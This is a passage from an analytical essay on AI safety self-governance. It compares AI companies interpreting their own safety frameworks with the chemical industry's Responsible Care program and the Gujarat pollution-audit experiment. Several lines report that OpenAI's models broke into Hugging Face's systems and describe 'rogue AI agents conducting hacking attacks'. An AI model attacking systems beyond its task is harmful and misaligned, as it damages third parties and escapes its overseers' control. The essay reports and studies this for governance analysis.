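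Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which prepares the way for binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. An iterative text should have a review or expiry date, a timeline for binding rules, specific duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. Readers can look for these signs while negotiators are still drafting. Floridi finds the Bletchley and Seoul texts mostly substitutive and thinks each further declaration without enforcement makes the next one less credible.

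The Seoul commitments have done better than this judgment suggests. Floridi accepts that the argument would be disproved by evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely, and within two years of the Seoul summit, California and the EU had legal rules that relied on company safety frameworks. But these are state and regional laws, and Floridi is mainly concerned with international governance. New York also dropped its proposed ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. The 2026 accord meets only some of Floridi's conditions. It gives duties to auditors and board committees but has no review date, timeline for legislation or public reporting.

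### Limits of the comparison

All six commitments changed, so they cannot show what keeps a commitment stable or how often commitments change. Bloomfield similarly argues that research on norms has suffered from biased case selection because it favored the promoters of change. Zhu's collection is a partial check because five of the twelve developers had published only one labeled version of their framework. But some of those frameworks may be too new to have needed a revision, and drift can change a framework's effect even if nobody revises the text.

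The cases also overlap. Anthropic appears in all five AI cases and the US government in most of them, so one change in Washington or one decision by Anthropic's leaders can affect several rows of the table. Libya is the only case from outside AI, and a war differs from a product launch in too many ways for that case to serve as a control.

The evidence about internal decisions is uneven. For Libya, a parliamentary inquiry questioned the head of the British armed forces about what he had wanted and when. The lawsuits over Anthropic's military limits made emails and meeting notes public. For the safety frameworks, outsiders rely mainly on the companies' own explanations, and Zhu's figures suggest that those explanations leave out much of what changed.

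## When those who promote a norm also carry it out

Anthropic argued for safety frameworks, wrote one of the first and still decides what its own framework requires. Most research on norms assumes instead that campaigners persuade governments or companies to accept a rule and then monitor compliance. A campaigner that also has to follow the rule can benefit from interpreting it leniently.

### Campaigners and the people they persuade

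The best-known account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life cycle of a norm into three stages. First, the norm's promoters, or "norm entrepreneurs," persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm "cascades" as other governments imitate them, partly to look legitimate and partly because of pressure to conform. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

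Twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years from 1848 to 1930, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, such a cascade rarely begins before a third of all states have accepted the norm, and many norms never reach that point.

In this account, the people who campaign for a norm are usually not the ones who must comply with it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, began campaigning for medical staff and the wounded to be treated as neutral after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross, but it was army commanders who had to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Dunant had no army, so he had nothing to gain from a narrow definition of "medical staff".

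A company that promotes a norm and adopts it alone can skip much of the persuasion. This saves time, but the company also misses the questions a reluctant party would have asked about exactly what it had to do and what would count as a breach. Finnemore and Sikkink note that writing a norm into international rules helps to clarify what violates it, which is often disputed. A company writing its own policy can leave violations undefined without anyone objecting.

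The norm may also lose its best-informed critics, because they now work for the organization it restrains. Betts and Orchard expect implementation to reopen disputes about meaning, but outsiders may never hear of these disputes if they take place between colleagues.

### Why proponents become implementers

Sometimes only a norm's proponents know enough to carry it out. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's research on the Mediterranean cleanup, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. AI companies have a similar advantage with their own models. In February 2026, OpenAI had to judge whether its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex could act on its own for long periods. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated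 California's new AI safety law*).

Sometimes no outside body checks whether a company follows a norm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack anyway, but decided how much to reveal.

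Proponents may also carry out a norm to keep regulators away or to influence regulation. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or the government distrusted. A company can also seek regulation that resembles what it already does. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

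Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. For now the effect would be limited, because SB 53 applies in full only to the largest developers. Kimura also accepted that the rules' protections might be necessary.

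Acting first can make a norm more credible. In mid-1997 Britain and France, which both produced landmines, decided to support a ban on them. Their support carried weight because, unlike countries that neither made nor used landmines, they had something to give up. About 60 states supported the ban that May, and 124 had joined the treaty by December. Anthropic claims its own policy had a similar effect, since two of its main rivals later adopted comparable ones.

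Finally, a proponent may carry out a norm itself because nobody else will bear the cost. The chemical company Du Pont is so large that it bears much of the damage when the whole industry's reputation suffers. King and Lenox argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that such a company gains from joining a voluntary program even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

Why a proponent carries out its own norm affects how long it is likely to keep doing so. A proponent that does the work because it has rare expertise could hand it over once others have learned to do it, while one that wants to keep regulators away has a reason to hold on to it.

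### Knowing the purpose and judging oneself

People who fought for a norm know what it was for, so they can act sensibly where the text has a gap. Examples are OpenAI's July disclosure and its September pause, which went further than its framework clearly required. But the disclosure deserves only partial credit. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pointed out that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

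The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the main drawback. OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed rule in the safety report it released with the model, and its internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed that the model had not shown the autonomy needed to trigger the rule under that reading. By launch day, OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and applied it to its own product. Outsiders have little reason to trust even a correct interpretation from a company that wants to launch. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous.

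A proponent in this position can also change a rule when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise on insider theft the same month it first applied the relevant safeguards. Such a change need not be cynical, since, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, nobody who promotes a norm considers it a bad one. Proponents may sincerely believe the revised rule is what they meant all along, which makes them poor judges of whether they have weakened it.

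Others may then copy the weaker version, as OpenAI may have done when it followed Anthropic in making an exception for when rivals are careless. Governments can have the same influence. Canada and Sweden replaced parts of the norm they had pioneered, and *‘Soft Contestation’ of the Responsibility to Protect* calls them "competitor entrepreneurs", somewhere between the norm's promoters and its opponents. Other supporters may find such a change harder to resist than an attack by Russia or China, because it comes from fellow supporters.

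### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry has a longer record of carrying out a norm it promotes. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care to improve its members' environmental and safety performance, along with their reputation, and required every member to join.

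The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but did not set limits on pollution. One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association threatened to expel persistent offenders but had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

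King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including the three years before the program began. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were larger than average and owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report. To combine 246 chemicals into one figure, King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity:

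*E* = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> *e*<sub>c</sub>

Here *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released in a year. The weight *w*<sub>c</sub> is 1 divided by the size of the smallest spill that the plant must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

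Large plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions *E*\* expected from a plant of a given size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. They used the difference between actual and expected emissions, *E* − *E*\*, to judge whether a plant was dirtier or cleaner than comparable plants, and tracked how that difference changed from year to year.

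Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main regressions. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between companies. But such a model estimates the program's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed progress, but more confident that it had not sped progress up.

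The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the program. Critics may have turned their attention to those companies because membership protected the others. Or members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The program may also have done more for safety than for pollution, as there is some evidence that member plants had fewer accidents in its first decade.

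King and Lenox trace the problem to what the association was trying to protect. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out. The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which their association could improve without reducing pollution.

### What outside certification changed

The association later tightened the program. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart. From 2005, members needed a certificate from an independent auditor, renewed every three years. The auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants.

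Two studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect, especially the second, because accidents are rare.

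The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass with a well-run system and modest goals. The auditors in the 2026 White House accord have a similar task.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since said that successful programs pressure members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially and give members a forum for changing the rules. According to a federal report he also cites, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The certification studies are less encouraging.

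### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence that auditing can work. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm may check the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its license for false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which usually would not have covered the cost of all the measurements.

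*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit arrangement for a random half of 473 plants.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate |
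| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | A technical agency, which repeats a random 20 percent |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing extra | Higher pay, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 6 percent |

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better group of auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

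Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, which puts them closer to the first column. Those evaluators can publish their findings, so a lenient report could damage their reputation more than one that sits unread at a pollution agency. But Gujarat also had a regulator that punished the worst polluters, and an honest audit of an AI company may change little if nobody can act on the result.

### Other checks on self-interpretation

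The evidence for other checks is thinner. Advance notice would give critics time to object to a new reading before a company relies on it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rule before the release. This seems right, but it is only one case. SB 53 does not require advance notice, so a company can wait until after a launch to explain a change.

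The best evidence for published comparisons of versions is Zhu's finding that Anthropic's marked-up copy exposed changes that a reader would otherwise have missed. A comparison does not help, however, if the company reinterprets the text without editing it.

**A separate body that approves exceptions** has worked best when a regulator backed it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear operators were few and competed less. The chemical association's board consisted of executives from the companies it was supposed to discipline. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group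 similarly work for the company whose launches they review.

When the law requires a company to follow its own policy, someone outside the company gains the power to interpret that policy. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. But the law is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed how companies act, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in it.

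Bonta has used other powers. He announced a subpoena the day after OpenAI signed the White House accord, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it meets conditions that include outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If either state wins, a court will have judged OpenAI's precautions by a standard OpenAI did not write.

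A government can also create a duty without a new statute. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces the history of the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganized federal agencies' annual audits to match it. The next year an executive order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and those that did poorly risked their technology budgets. Government contractors followed, and several states gave companies that used the framework a defense against lawsuits over data breaches.

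The Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights never became binding because it targeted companies that did not depend on federal money, and no member of Congress sponsored a draft law. Liu thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because AI companies want government contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can also use its contracts to remove limits a company has set.

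### Outsiders distort norms too

Outsiders do not always interpret a norm more faithfully, since some lack the right knowledge. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Projects that their methods couldn't justify were already at a disadvantage, so the economists did not have to oppose the aim itself. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by concentrating on dangers that are easy to test for.

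Outsiders also have their own politics and interests. The US testing institute changed its priorities when the administration changed, and the outside auditors in Gujarat filed false reports. A company's own safety staff may understand a norm better than either group and care about it more.

These problems are a reason to choose and equip outsiders carefully. In Gujarat, changing the auditors' incentives was enough to make the same auditors more honest. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programs may need penalties from "informed outsiders", but outsiders need data to be informed. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because American law made every large plant report its emissions, and they doubted that anyone could repeat the study in many other industries. AI companies publish nothing as uniform as those emissions reports, and Anthropic removed much of the most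 informative evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

One way to use both kinds of knowledge is to let the company propose how a rule applies and have someone with no stake in the launch decide disputed cases. The company's experts would still do most of the work, but they would have to persuade somebody, as Dunant did. The outsider might still have political motives. Using more than one outsider reduces that risk, but only if each can get access to the models, which the British institute could not count on in 2026.
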